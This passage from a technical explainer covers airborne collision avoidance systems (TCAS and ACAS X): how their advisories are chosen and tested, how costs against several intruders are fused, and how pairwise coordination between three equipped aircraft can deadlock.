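# Stress Testing Collision Avoidance When Three or More Aircraft or Drones Converge

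## How collision avoidance works and why it is tested two aircraft at a time

An airborne collision avoidance system tracks nearby aircraft and, when one comes dangerously close, instructs the pilot or autopilot to manoeuvre. It acts in roughly the last minute before a possible collision, after other protections have failed. Airspace design and flight planning keep most traffic apart, and air traffic controllers separate much of the rest. The on-board system works independently of these protections so that it can catch their errors. Airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which came into wide use in the mid-1990s. Its successor is the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X), which the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) developed with MIT Lincoln Laboratory and other organisations.

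Jet transports now collide in mid-air about once in every 650 million flight hours. In *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025) put that at close to a hundredth of the 1970 rate, although jet traffic has grown eightfold since then. TCAS contributed to the decline, as did better radar, training and procedures. Much of the evidence for TCAS's own contribution comes from simulations, nearly all of which involve exactly two aircraft. Two-aircraft simulations don't show how the same equipment behaves when a third or fourth aircraft arrives at the same moment, which is harder to test.

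### What TCAS does

A TCAS unit interrogates the transponders of the aircraft around it by radio and works out their range, bearing and altitude from the replies. Any aircraft it tracks is called an intruder. If an intruder becomes a concern, the crew hears a traffic alert, which helps them look for the other aircraft and prepare. If the danger grows, TCAS issues a resolution advisory (RA), an instruction to manoeuvre, usually 20 to 40 seconds before the possible collision.

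TCAS gives only vertical RAs. Some restrict the aircraft's vertical speed, such as by prohibiting a climb or limiting the rate of descent. Others require a climb or descent at 1,500 feet per minute. If that is not enough, TCAS can increase the required rate to 2,500 feet per minute, but only after a weaker RA in the same direction. The direction, up or down, is called the RA's sense. The cockpit display marks the vertical rates to avoid in red and those to fly in green.

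To choose an RA, TCAS extends the paths of both aircraft in straight lines. If the time to closest approach and the predicted miss distance are both small, it projects a standard climb and a standard descent and picks the sense, up or down, that gives more vertical separation. It then selects the mildest RA in that sense that gives the required separation. In an example from Katz and colleagues, the requirement is 400 feet and the chosen sense is down. The milder options of limiting or stopping the climb give too little separation, so TCAS orders a descent at 1,500 feet per minute.

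This simple core is surrounded by many special rules for sensor error, reversals and slow pilots, and engineers find it hard to predict what changing any one of them will do. The straight-line assumption is also a weakness. In 2002 two TCAS-equipped aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany after one crew followed a controller's instruction that contradicted its RA. A timely reversal of the other aircraft's RA would have prevented the collision, but the TCAS logic at the time did not allow it.

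Any simulation also needs an assumption about how pilots respond. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, assumed that pilots comply perfectly, but only five seconds after the first RA and three seconds after each later one. EUROCONTROL's *European Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xa Change Proposal (CP)1 validation report* (2022), from the European air traffic organisation, uses five seconds for the first RA and two and a half for later ones. These delays matter because an aircraft descending at 1,500 feet per minute loses 125 feet in five seconds, so two aircraft can swap vertical positions after the RA but before either pilot moves the controls.

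### The ACAS X cost table

ACAS X replaces most of the rules with a table that lists the expected penalty for every available manoeuvre in each situation that an aircraft and one intruder can be in. The system selects the manoeuvre with the lowest expected penalty. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) describes how the designers fill in the table.

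They start by writing the problem as a Markov decision process, a standard way of modelling a chain of decisions whose outcomes are partly random. It has four ingredients:

- The state describes the situation. For vertical RAs it consists of the altitude difference, the vertical rate of each aircraft, the RA already in force, and the time left until the two aircraft lose horizontal separation. That last number stands in for the whole horizontal picture, which a climb or descent can do little to change.
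- The actions are the possible RAs, including none.
- The transition model gives the probability of each next state. It treats the intruder's vertical accelerations as random and the pilot's delay as variable.
- The costs are very large for a collision and small for issuing an RA, with further small charges for strengthening or reversing one. Without the small charges the system would alert constantly.

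Dynamic programming then solves the problem backwards in time. At the moment of potential collision the costs are known: high if the aircraft are at the same altitude, zero if they are well apart. One step earlier, the cost of an action is its immediate cost plus the average cost of the states it might lead to, on the assumption that the system acts as well as possible from there on. In symbols,

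C(s, a) = c(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × min C(s′, a′)

where s is the current state, a the action, c the immediate cost and P the probability of moving to state s′. The sum runs over all next states, and the minimum over all actions a′ available there. Repeating this step back to the start of the encounter takes account of every possible trajectory without listing them one by one.

The result sometimes surprised people who had spent years on TCAS. When an intruder is at nearly the same altitude and there is still time, the best action can be to wait, because random motion will probably show which aircraft will end up higher. An early resolution advisory (RA) might commit the pilot to the wrong vertical direction.

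The optimisation is done before flight, so in flight ACAS X only has to use the resulting table. Once a second, it updates its estimate of the situation. Because the sensors are imperfect, this estimate is a set of possible states, each with a probability, and ACAS X averages the table's costs over the set. It then adds costs that depend on circumstances, such as a penalty for descending close to the ground or for violating a coordination message from another equipped aircraft (one that carries its own collision avoidance system), and chooses the RA with the lowest total.

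This approach is practical because the table describes only one intruder. Kochenderfer and colleagues estimated in 2012 that an adequate model might need 10 million states. Their table took up about 300 megabytes, and a desktop computer could optimise it in ten minutes. A second intruder would add its own altitude difference, vertical rate and time to loss of separation, and the table would need an entry for every combination of these with the existing states. If, for illustration, each of the three quantities took 30 values, there would be 27,000 times as many states. The table would grow from 10 million states to 270 billion, and from 300 megabytes to about 8 terabytes. Optimising it would take at least six months. With a third intruder, the table would exceed 200 petabytes.

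ACAS X therefore keeps the single-intruder table, looks up each intruder separately and then combines the values, a step known as utility fusion. The table is not optimised for three aircraft together, so even a good table does not guarantee that the system will work well in a multi-threat encounter, in which one aircraft must avoid two or more others at once.

### The ACAS X family

ACAS Xa is the direct replacement for TCAS on large aircraft. RTCA, the US body that writes avionics standards, accepted it in September 2018, and its current standard is DO-385A. ACAS Xu, for larger drones, has the standard DO-386, published in 2020, and ACAS sXu, for small drones, has DO-396, from 2022. Both drone systems can order turns as well as climbs and descents. ACAS Xr is meant for helicopters and other rotorcraft. In 2025, Katz and colleagues described it as a future system and said that January's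 collision between a regional jet and an Army helicopter over Washington showed the need for it. TCAS was still the mandated system when they wrote.

### Testing on pairs

Mid-air collisions are too rare to count, so testers count near mid-air collisions (NMACs). An NMAC occurs when two aircraft are within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Katz and colleagues cite an estimate that fewer than one NMAC in ten would be an actual collision.

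Even NMACs are rare, so the test cases have to come from an encounter model, a statistical model that can generate as many realistic close encounters as needed. Kochenderfer, Espindle and colleagues (2008), in *Correlated Encounter Model for Cooperative Aircraft in the National Airspace System*, built the US model from nine months of recordings by more than 120 radars, covering about 24 million flight hours. One part of the model generates the aircraft's starting altitudes, speeds and angle of approach. The other generates how each aircraft turns, climbs and accelerates from second to second. Both parts preserve the correlations in the radar data, so the model does not produce, for example, aircraft at cruising altitude flying at landing-approach speeds.

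Each draw gives the paths that two aircraft would follow over about a minute if neither had a collision avoidance system. A simulator runs the encounter once without the system and once with it, and repeats this for millions of draws, which is called Monte Carlo simulation. The risk ratio is the probability of an NMAC with the system divided by the probability without it. For TCAS version 7.1, MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2018) found a risk ratio of 1.59 percent when both aircraft carry TCAS and both pilots respond. The ratio rises to 9.61 percent when one pilot ignores the RAs, and to 12.29 percent when the intruder has no collision avoidance system. TCAS therefore cuts the risk by a factor of about 60 in the best of these three cases and about 8 in the worst.

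Even a system with a low risk ratio can cause some NMACs. Some of the NMACs that remain are encounters the system failed to resolve, while others are induced, meaning the aircraft would have passed safely if the system had issued no advisory. EUROCONTROL counts the two kinds separately, which revealed a flaw in ACAS Xa. Between 5,000 and 13,500 feet, when both aircraft carried a collision avoidance system, Xa did slightly worse than TCAS. The analysts traced the difference to induced NMACs in which one aircraft was chasing the other vertically and Xa ordered a level-off that took it through the other's altitude.

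Over whole encounter sets, ACAS Xa comes out ahead. Lee and colleagues reproduce results that Lincoln Laboratory presented to RTCA for version 0.10.3 of Xa, compared with TCAS 7.1 on the same encounters:

| Encounter set | Encounters | NMAC probability, TCAS 7.1 | NMAC probability, ACAS Xa | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLCEM (the US model) | 5,956,128 | 0.0002179 | 0.0001744 | 20% |
| SAVAL | 75,173,906 | 0.0004361 | 0.0003627 | 17% |
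| SA01 | 100,000 | 0.04106 | 0.01873 | 54% |

The SA01 set in the third row is named after a fault that investigators found in an earlier version of TCAS after Überlingen. It consists of vertical chases of the kind that triggers this fault, so its NMAC probabilities are about a hundred times higher than the others. The 54 percent therefore measures robustness in one difficult geometry and does not represent ordinary traffic, for which 17 to 20 percent is the better guide. On a further set of 293,101 encounters, Xa issued 52 percent fewer alerts and 46 percent fewer reversals, so the gain did not come from alerting more often.

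EUROCONTROL's simulations, on encounters drawn from European radar data, produced similar results. Xa was 16 percent safer than TCAS when intruders did not broadcast their satellite position and 24 percent safer when they did. The simulations covered 9 million safety encounters and about 140 million combinations of encounter and system behaviour, and ran on cloud computers for about three months. Every encounter was, by definition, a pair of aircraft trajectories.

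### How rare a third aircraft is

Researchers have long tended to test collision avoidance pairwise, on encounters between exactly two aircraft. *ACAS safety studies* (Carpenter, 2004), a review of the field for EUROCONTROL, devotes one section to encounters between several aircraft and the rest to pairs. The 2008 US model includes only pairs because, according to Kochenderfer and colleagues, two-aircraft encounters are by far the most likely.

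The recorded data support them. A search of nine months of US radar data found 3,803 multi-threat encounters, of which 95 percent involved three aircraft and only about 190 involved four or more. Most of the multi-threat encounters began with two aircraft and were then joined by another. More recently, EUROCONTROL reported that simultaneous RAs against two intruders make up less than 1 percent of observed RAs in both Europe and the United States. Monitoring has recorded only one RA against three intruders at once, and all the aircraft involved were military.

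So few cases make a multi-aircraft encounter model difficult to build. Dean, del Hierro Mosteiro and colleagues (2022), in *Description of Collision Avoidance Fast-time Evaluator (CAFE) Revised Encounter Model for Europe*, list the restriction to pairs among the main limitations of the current European model. They had made multi-aircraft encounters by joining pairs, but had not yet linked these to how often such encounters happen. Without that link, a simulation can show that a system fails in some three-aircraft geometry, but not how much the failure adds to the risk of flying.

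EUROCONTROL faced the same problem when it assessed ACAS Xa. Under its acceptance criteria, Xa's risk ratio in multi-aircraft encounters should be no worse than that of TCAS. The analysts did not simulate these encounters themselves, because they had no way of knowing whether adding a third aircraft to their synthetic pairs would resemble real traffic. They relied instead on American simulations, some deliberately stressful and some meant to be typical, in which Xa did better than TCAS.

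That decision seems reasonable for estimating average risk in today's airline traffic. If under 1 percent of encounters involve multiple threats, even poor results in them would change the average only slightly, unless they were very poor. Rarity is a weaker argument where traffic is changing. The US model is based on recordings of almost exclusively piloted aircraft, and Kochenderfer and colleagues themselves warn against applying it to drones without adjustment.

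Two-aircraft tests can also mislead about the encounters they do cover. When EUROCONTROL replayed real radar encounters, ACAS Xa produced 39 percent more vertical deviations of over 300 feet than TCAS did. It produced fewer in synthetic encounters, but the analysts trusted the radar data more. A large deviation is harmless in a two-aircraft simulation if the aircraft miss each other, but in real airspace it may carry one of them towards a third. EUROCONTROL expected this to trigger further RAs only rarely, because multi-threat encounters are infrequent. Its two-aircraft simulations could not test that expectation.

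## How ACAS X combines several threats into one advisory

A pilot can follow only one vertical instruction at a time, so a system that evaluates each intruder separately has to combine its results into one instruction, even though they may conflict. *Decomposition methods for optimized collision avoidance with multiple threats* (2011), a conference paper from the early ACAS X research, explains that these rare multi-threat encounters are hard because a manoeuvre that avoids one intruder may put the aircraft in the way of another. The paper compares several ways of using the solution for one threat to make a decision about many.

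TCAS chooses a resolution advisory (RA) against each threat and then reconciles the RAs, whereas ACAS X combines the costs of each manoeuvre across all the threats before choosing an RA.

### How TCAS reconciles its advisories

TCAS runs its ordinary two-aircraft logic on every threat, meaning every intruder it would alert against. If all the resulting RAs have the same sense, it issues the strongest. For example, if one RA is to stop descending and another is to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, TCAS issues the climb, which satisfies both.

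If the senses differ, TCAS either chooses one sense for all the threats or limits the vertical speed in both directions so that the aircraft stays close to level. According to EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Guide* (2025), TCAS version 7.0 introduced the more sophisticated multi-threat logic and became available at the beginning of 1999.

*Robust Airborne Collision Avoidance through Dynamic Programming* (Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2011) compares the TCAS method to command arbitration, in which a separate piece of software recommends an action for each intruder and an arbiter selects one of the recommendations. The simplest arbiter always follows the recommendation for the closest intruder. That is often good enough, because one intruder is usually much closer than the rest, but cases where it fails are easy to construct. Suppose two intruders approach 400 feet apart in altitude and the own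 aircraft (the one carrying the system) is between them, slightly nearer to the upper one. The arbiter orders a descent away from the upper intruder and into the path of the lower one. Even waiting would have been better than issuing this RA, which the system would later have to reverse.

TCAS avoids this mistake. Asmar (2013), in *Airborne Collision Avoidance in Mixed Equipage Environments*, plotted the RAs that TCAS gives against two level intruders 400 feet apart. TCAS treats the pair almost as a single aircraft with a larger protected zone and tends to send the own aircraft over or under both. Asmar judged that this works well against two intruders but less well against more.

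Asmar had another reason for not copying the TCAS rules into ACAS X. Rules that reconcile RAs have to refer to particular RAs, so engineers would have to rewrite the multi-threat logic if the list of available RAs changed. One of the main attractions of ACAS X was that they could change the model, recompute the table and load it without rewriting anything. Arbitration also discards useful information. A recommendation to descend does not show whether climbing would have been nearly as good or disastrous, and that difference may determine which advisory is best when a second aircraft is nearby.

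### Two ways to fuse costs

The ACAS X table gives a cost for every manoeuvre, so the system can compare second-best and third-best options across intruders. Asmar's MIT master's thesis, which Kochenderfer co-supervised, describes how a development version of ACAS X did this. The thesis predates the first published ACAS X standard by five years.

Let Cᵢ(a) be the cost of manoeuvre a against intruder i, on the assumption that i is the only intruder. In Asmar's version this includes both the cost from the table and the costs added in flight, whereas earlier proposals had fused the table costs alone. A fusion rule turns the separate costs for N intruders into a single cost C(a), and the system chooses the manoeuvre for which C(a) is lowest. Asmar tested two rules:

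- Min-sum: C(a) = C₁(a) + C₂(a) + … + C_N(a)
- Min-max: C(a) = the largest of C₁(a), C₂(a), …, C_N(a)

Asmar made up the following costs to show that the two rules can disagree:

| | No alert | Climb | Descend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost against intruder 1 | 13 | 11 | 7 |
| Cost against intruder 2 | 15 | 0 | 8 |
| Sum | 28 | 11 | 15 |
| Maximum | 15 | 11 | 8 |

The best choice is to descend against intruder 1 alone and to climb against intruder 2 alone. Min-sum selects the climb because it has no cost against intruder 2 and its total of 11 is the lowest in the row. Min-max selects the descent because its cost is at most 8 against either aircraft, while the climb has a cost of 11 against intruder 1. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos call min-max the guaranteed cost strategy because it minimises the worst of the separate costs.

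Adding these costs is a problem because they include the small penalty for alerting the pilot as well as the risk of collision. If they measured only collision risk, adding them would be the natural choice, since the expected number of collisions with two aircraft is the sum of the expected numbers with each. By that measure, the climb in the example is better.

### How adding costs delays an alert

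A system that alerts against two intruders at once gives the pilot only one RA, but min-sum counts the alert penalty twice because each intruder's cost already includes it. With five intruders, it counts the penalty five times. This overstates the penalty for alerting, so the system waits longer to alert.

The effect shows up in an encounter that Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos drew from a multi-aircraft model based on radar data. Neither intruder had a collision avoidance system, and intruder 2 was already moving away. Eleven seconds into the encounter, the costs were as follows (the last two columns apply the two rules to their figures):

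| Manoeuvre | Intruder 1 | Intruder 2 | Sum | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No alert | 0.00601 | 0 | 0.00601 | 0.00601 |
| Descend at 1,500 ft/min | 0.00595 | 0.001 | 0.00695 | 0.00595 |
| Climb at 1,500 ft/min | 0.00741 | 0.001 | 0.00841 | 0.00741 |

Intruder 2 was flying away and posed no significant threat, so the 0.001 against it is evidently just the cost of issuing an alert. Min-max ignores this value because intruder 1 has the largest cost in every row, and it orders the descent. Min-sum adds the 0.001 to both manoeuvres, which is enough to give not alerting the lowest total cost. This would have delayed the response to intruder 1, which was approaching.

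The simulation used min-max. The own aircraft descended, strengthened its descent 14 seconds later and passed safely between the two intruders. With TCAS in the same encounter, the aircraft started climbing too late to pass over both intruders and had an NMAC with intruder 1. This is a single encounter that the developers picked as an illustration, so it is weak evidence that min-max is better than TCAS. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos also pointed out that if intruder 2 had been a more pressing threat, the min-max aircraft would have had to climb again right after descending. In their larger simulations, min-sum alerted less often than min-max and resulted in more NMACs.

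### Why neither rule can alert early

Min-max removes the double counting but shares a limitation with min-sum. Asmar stated as a theorem that if not alerting is the best choice against each intruder alone, it is also the best choice after fusion by either rule.

The proof assumes that Cᵢ(none) ≤ Cᵢ(a) for every intruder i and every manoeuvre a, where Cᵢ(none) is the cost of not alerting and Cᵢ(a) is the cost of manoeuvre a.

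- For min-sum, add up these inequalities over all the intruders. The sum of the costs of not alerting is then no greater than the sum of the costs of a.
- For min-max, let k be the intruder against which not alerting costs most. Then the largest cost of not alerting is C_k(none), which is at most C_k(a), which in turn is at most the largest cost of a.

In both cases no manoeuvre a has a lower fused cost than staying silent. (Asmar proves the min-max case by contradiction, which takes longer.)

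The theorem also holds for any other fusion rule in which raising the cost against one intruder never lowers the fused cost. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos require this property of every fusion rule. It guarantees that replacing the costs of not alerting with the costs of a, one intruder at a time, leaves the fused cost the same or raises it at each step. Engineers therefore can't avoid the limitation by using a different formula to combine whole costs, unless they give up this property, which any sensible formula should have.

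This matters most when an aircraft is between two others. Asmar compared the fusion rules on level intruders at 7,300 and 7,700 feet, approaching head-on. If the own aircraft is level at 7,500 feet, it is 200 feet from each intruder, so it could hold its altitude against either one alone and still avoid an NMAC. To pass 100 feet above both, it has to climb 300 feet. At 1,500 feet per minute that takes 12 seconds, plus a five-second pilot delay and the time needed to build up the climb. Going below both takes just as long. The system may therefore need to move the aircraft well before either intruder alone would justify an alert, which the theorem rules out.

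However, fusion can delay an alert that would come sooner against one intruder. Suppose, in the same position, that the penalty for each intruder is 10 for not alerting, 5 for moving away from it and 20 for moving towards it. The system would climb if only the lower intruder were present and descend if only the upper one were. With both present, min-max gives climbing and descending a penalty of 20 each and not alerting a penalty of 10, so the system does not alert. Under min-sum the penalties are 25, 25 and 20, so again it does not alert. Katz and colleagues give a similar example with turns, in which the fused logic gives no manoeuvre when intruders are equally far to the left and right. In Asmar's plots, min-max also alerts somewhat later than the single-intruder logic, especially when the own aircraft is between the intruders, and min-sum alerts in a still smaller region.

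Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos described one rule that gets around the theorem, which Richard Williams of Lincoln Laboratory had proposed. It splits each cost into a part for collisions and a part for the action itself, such as the alert penalty. It adds up the collision parts but counts only the largest action part. Suppose two intruders each have a collision cost of 3 if the system stays silent and 1.5 if it advises a climb, and the alert penalty is 2. With either intruder alone, the total cost is 3 for silence and 1.5 + 2 = 3.5 for a climb, so the system stays silent. With both, the total is 6 for silence and 1.5 + 1.5 + 2 = 5 for a climb, so the system advises a climb.

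The split works here because one manoeuvre reduces the risk from both intruders. It helps less when the aircraft is between two intruders, because every move away from one is a move towards the other. It also requires a table that stores the two parts separately. Asmar's thesis evaluates only min-sum and min-max, but it suggests another possible remedy, which is to reward alerting once several intruders are close enough.

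### Ignoring intruders that are not threats

Like the intruder that was flying away in the earlier example, any aircraft the system tracks contributes costs that can change the decision, even if it is too far away to matter. Asmar's solution was to count an intruder only if the system would alert against it in isolation. The thesis calls this arbitration, but unlike the command arbitration in TCAS, it only decides which intruders to include, and fusion still chooses the manoeuvre.

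With arbitration, a single threat produces the same RA at the same moment however many harmless aircraft are nearby. The choice between min-sum and min-max then matters much less, and the two give very similar advisories in Asmar's plots. Some delay remains when the own aircraft is between two threats, because both pass the test and their costs still favor opposite maneuvers.

Arbitration removes the penalty for manoeuvring towards an aircraft that is not a threat, which can lead to a new conflict. Suppose a threat is approaching at the same altitude, and another aircraft is flying level 600 feet below without being a threat. Climbing and descending may be equally good against the threat. The penalty for descending towards the lower aircraft would make a climb the better choice, but arbitration has removed it. If the system orders a descent, the lower aircraft may become a threat during the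 manoeuvre, leaving less time to deal with both. This sequence is plausible because most recorded multi-threat encounters began with two aircraft and gained a third.

### Levelling off between two threats

An aircraft between two others can sometimes stay level and let one pass above and the other below. The single-intruder table has no RA for this, because each of its RAs restricts or commands movement in only one direction. Asmar therefore gave ACAS X a multi-threat level-off (MTLO), which limits climb or descent to 250 feet per minute. TCAS already had several advisories of this type.

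Adding the MTLO to the table would have been the simplest approach, but the system might then have issued it against a single intruder, which is undesirable. Asmar kept it outside the table and had the system decide on it by means of three checks:

- Against at least two threats, the best RAs in isolation must have opposite senses, for example a climb against one and a descent against the other.
- If coordination messages from other equipped aircraft forbid both climbing and descending, and the own aircraft has to obey them, an MTLO is the only choice left.
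- The system may not issue an MTLO when the own aircraft is too close in altitude to an unequipped intruder and is not moving away from it fast enough.

The check on unequipped intruders is needed because leveling off preserves the current vertical separation. If the own aircraft levels off less than 100 feet above or below an intruder that continues on its path, it may fly into an NMAC. Flying between equipped intruders is safer because the upper one should climb and the lower one should descend, which widens the gap. Unequipped intruders can't be relied on to do this.

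Asmar illustrates this with an own aircraft that meets two unequipped intruders whose altitudes are too close together to pass between. In the example, a check prevents the system from ordering a level-off within 150 feet of an unequipped intruder unless the two aircraft are separating vertically at more than 250 feet per minute. Without the check, the system orders a descent, changes it to an MTLO, orders a descent again and then increases the rate to 2,500 feet per minute. With the check, it keeps the original descent, so the aircraft passes with enough room and the pilot avoids three changes of instruction.

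The checks change the outcome of the earlier cost example, in which the RAs had opposite senses: a descent for intruder 1 and a climb for intruder 2. If both intruders were equipped, or far enough away in altitude, the complete logic would presumably level off instead of following either min-sum or min-max. Fused costs would decide the direction mainly where the rules bar a level-off. When the RAs for several threats all have the same sense, the costs are less likely to conflict, and the main question is how strong the RA should be. ACAS X therefore still depends on a few hand-written rules in the very geometry where fusion works least well. Asmar recognised this and listed a more principled way of issuing the MTLO as further work.

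An RA that is not in the table also complicates the next decision, because the RA in force is part of the state that the system looks up. The table has no entry for an MTLO, so the system records it as "do not climb" if the own aircraft is level or climbing, and as "do not descend" if it is descending.

The system also uses the same current RA for every intruder, since the pilot is following only one. As a result, once it has alerted against one aircraft, the table no longer penalizes a first alert against another, so the system can treat a nearby aircraft as a threat too early. Asmar judged this effect to be relatively small. It counteracts the delay from double counting, but only after the first RA, so it doesn't make that RA any earlier.

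### What the separate costs leave out

The main advantage of fusion is speed. For each additional intruder, the system estimates one more state, looks up one more set of costs and includes them in the sum or maximum, so computing time should grow linearly with the number of intruders. Asmar confirmed this by timing min-max with arbitration and the MTLO on a single processor core, for up to 16 intruders. Choosing an RA took at most a few milliseconds on average. Because the system decides only once a second, computing time is no obstacle even in traffic far denser than today's.

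Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos define each cost as the expected cost of performing a manoeuvre for one step and then following the best single-intruder logic, ignoring all other intruders. The drawback is that, although the next step is realistic, everything after it assumes an encounter with only one other aircraft.

For the aircraft at 7,500 feet, the cost of waiting is low against the upper intruder partly because the aircraft could still descend later if that intruder came down, and low against the lower intruder partly because the aircraft could still climb. But each of these escape routes leads towards the other intruder. Neither cost includes this information, so no rule for combining the two costs can recover it.

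Leaving aside the costs added in flight, min-max never overestimates the cost of a manoeuvre, but it may underestimate it considerably. It uses the largest of the costs calculated for each intruder separately, and any plan that avoids both intruders must cost at least as much as the best plan for avoiding either one alone. Underestimating does no harm if it affects every option equally, since only the comparison matters. It does harm when one option, often waiting, depends more than the others on an escape route that a third aircraft has closed. Min-sum can err in either direction because it overcounts the penalties for alerting but underestimates the cost of later manoeuvres in the same way as min-max.

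The separate costs also leave out how the other aircraft will react, because the single-intruder table treats the intruder's vertical accelerations as random. A real intruder with its own collision avoidance system will respond to the own aircraft and to any third aircraft nearby, so it may level off or reverse because of traffic that does not concern the own aircraft. The logic Asmar describes accounts for such reactions only through rules outside the table, which are the coordination messages and the check that treats equipped and unequipped intruders differently.

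Asmar suggested two ways to improve on this. One is to enlarge the table as computer memory becomes cheaper, so that it can represent more than one intruder or distinguish equipped intruders from unequipped ones. Even distinguishing them by equipment would at least double the table's size. The other is to keep the present table and, once a multi-threat encounter begins, compute a solution for all the aircraft involved. This requires more computation for each decision. Researchers working on dense drone traffic later tried a third approach, learning corrections to the fused costs.

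### From the thesis to the published standard

The certified system may differ from the 2013 prototype in some details. The first full specification was RTCA's *Minimum Operational Performance Standards for Airborne Collision Avoidance System X* (2018), which is sold commercially. RTCA and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, published the current edition in June 2023. In March 2025, ACAS Xa joined TCAS 7.1 as an approved system in European airspace.

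The logic kept changing after the first edition. In 2022, EUROCONTROL evaluated the version described in a US technical standard order of February 2020, which included changes to the part of the system that selects RAs. EUROCONTROL's pairwise simulations do not show how much the multi-threat rules had changed from Asmar's.

The best public evidence on this point is the 2025 review by Katz and colleagues, including Asmar, Kochenderfer and other Lincoln Laboratory engineers. They write that ACAS X finds each action's lowest expected utility across all the intruders, then chooses the action for which this value is highest. Utility is cost with the sign reversed, so this is the same as min-max fusion, and the central choice of the thesis appears to have survived. Their account of multi-threat encounters covers only the fusion rule, not arbitration, the MTLO checks or limits such as the 150 feet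 in Asmar's example, so those details are firmly established only for the prototype.

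## How equipped aircraft coordinate in pairs and how three can deadlock

If two aircraft at the same altitude both climb at 1,500 feet per minute, they will still be at the same altitude when they meet. To avoid this, equipped aircraft exchange coordination messages by radio. ACAS X has to share the airspace with TCAS, so it uses TCAS's existing messages, each of which concerns only two aircraft.

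### How two aircraft settle on opposite senses

Suppose aircraft A and B are converging and A's system alerts first. It selects a climb and sends B a message that forbids upward RAs. When B's system alerts a second or two later, it can select only downward RAs, although it still selects the RA's strength. It then sends A a message that forbids downward RAs.

If A and B alert at the same moment, both may select a climb before either receives the other's message. *The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System* (Kuchar and Drumm, 2007) describes the tie-break. Every equipped aircraft has a transponder with a unique 24-bit number, its Mode S address. The aircraft with the lower address keeps its climb, and the other reverses to a descent. The address is unrelated to altitude or speed and is used here only to ensure that exactly one of the two reverses.

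According to Asmar, a system can use the messages to forbid a sense, cancel an earlier restriction and add a few bits for checking consistency, but not to send its full position and speed or anything about a third aircraft. Asmar writes the two restrictions as "do not climb" and "do not descend". ICAO, the UN's civil aviation agency, gives them as "do not pass above" and "do not pass below" in its *Proposals for the amendment of Annex 10, Volume IV* (2020). Each restriction is therefore relative to the aircraft that sent it, which becomes important when there are two senders.

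Addresses also govern reversals. Under ICAO's rules, only the lower-address aircraft in TCAS 7.1 can start a reversal when predicted separation is inadequate. The other aircraft reverses only to comply. ACAS X also lets the higher-address aircraft start such a reversal, but only while it holds no restriction from the other aircraft. In both systems, an aircraft may start at most one such reversal per threat in an encounter.

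The scheme has been dependable for pairs. As of 2013, Asmar knew of no case in which two coordinated aircraft had issued incompatible RAs in TCAS service.

### Forced cooperation in ACAS X

Asmar calls the ACAS X version of this scheme forced cooperation. In its basic form, the higher-address aircraft adds an infinite cost to every RA in the forbidden sense, and the cost table stays the same. In one simulated encounter, a climb at 1,500 feet per minute had the lowest cost for both aircraft at 18 seconds. One second later, the message reached the higher-address aircraft and ruled out every upward RA, so its lowest-cost option became a descent at 1,500 feet per minute.

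Asmar made four changes to the basic scheme:

- If the higher-address aircraft alerts first, the other has to accept its choice. Otherwise the first aircraft might have to reverse a manoeuvre that it has already begun.
- The lower-address aircraft incurs a penalty for choosing a sense that conflicts with a restriction it has received, even when it has the right to do so.
- When the higher-address aircraft has to reverse, a large cost stops the system from withdrawing the RA instead. Without this cost, the pilot might see an RA disappear and then return in the opposite sense.
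- For some seconds after a restriction arrives, switching to a different RA costs more. This gives the other aircraft time to respond, with an exception if that aircraft is manoeuvring the wrong way.

The thesis tested these schemes on 1.33 million encounters between two equipped aircraft. The last column below shows only induced NMACs, again as a share of the NMACs that would occur without any system.

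| Scheme | Risk ratio | Induced NMACs only |
|---|---|---|
| No coordination | 5.33% | 3.13% |
| Basic forced cooperation | 0.658% | 0.456% |
| With the first three changes | 0.292% | 0.196% |
| With all four changes | 0.185% | 0.101% |

Basic coordination cuts the risk by a factor of eight, and the four changes cut it by a further factor of 3.6. Without coordination, the systems cause more than half of the remaining NMACs. In a further test on two-aircraft encounters, Asmar kept the full scheme but had one pilot ignore every RA. The risk ratio was 2.19 or 2.67 percent, depending on which pilot ignored the RAs. Even the higher figure is about half the 5.33 percent for two responsive pilots whose systems did not coordinate. An aircraft that manoeuvres without coordinating can thus be more dangerous than one that does not respond.

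TCAS had a risk ratio of 0.254 percent in the same comparison, so the full scheme was safer overall. It also caused nearly twice as many induced NMACs as TCAS, which Asmar identified as a problem for further study. (MIT Lincoln Laboratory's figure of 1.59 percent for TCAS comes from a separate study, so it isn't directly comparable.)

A weakness of adding these penalties in flight is that the table is still computed as if the system could choose any sense later. Asmar also tried building the restrictions into the table, which increased its size from 15.1 million to 75.5 million states. The risk ratio fell only from 0.185 to 0.183 percent, so Asmar recommended the smaller table.

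### What changes with a third aircraft

Three equipped aircraft form three pairs, and each pair coordinates its senses separately. In Asmar's design, a system sends another aircraft a restriction only if it would alert against that aircraft alone, and it bases the restriction on the sense it would choose in that case. Even if the system issues an MTLO, the RA to stay nearly level between threats, it still sends "do not climb" to the aircraft it would pass above and "do not descend" to the one it would pass below.

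Pairwise coordination usually works for three aircraft. Suppose the pairs agree that A will pass above B and C, and that B will pass above C. A receives "do not descend" from both of the others, C receives "do not climb" from both, and B receives one of each. Lee and colleagues write that the aircraft with conflicting messages normally stays level while the others climb or descend around it.

To see how this can fail, draw an arrow from each aircraft to the one it is to pass above. The normal case has the arrows A→B, B→C and A→C. Now reverse the last arrow, so that C is to pass above A. The messages become:

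| Receiving aircraft | "Do not climb" comes from | "Do not descend" comes from |
|---|---|---|
| A | C | B |
| B | A | C |
| C | B | A |

Every aircraft has now received both restrictions, so all three level off. If they are converging at nearly the same altitude, none of them gains separation. The arrows require A to be above B, B above C and C above A, which is impossible. Each aircraft has received the same messages that B received in the normal case, so it can't determine from them whether it is in the middle of a workable order or part of a cycle.

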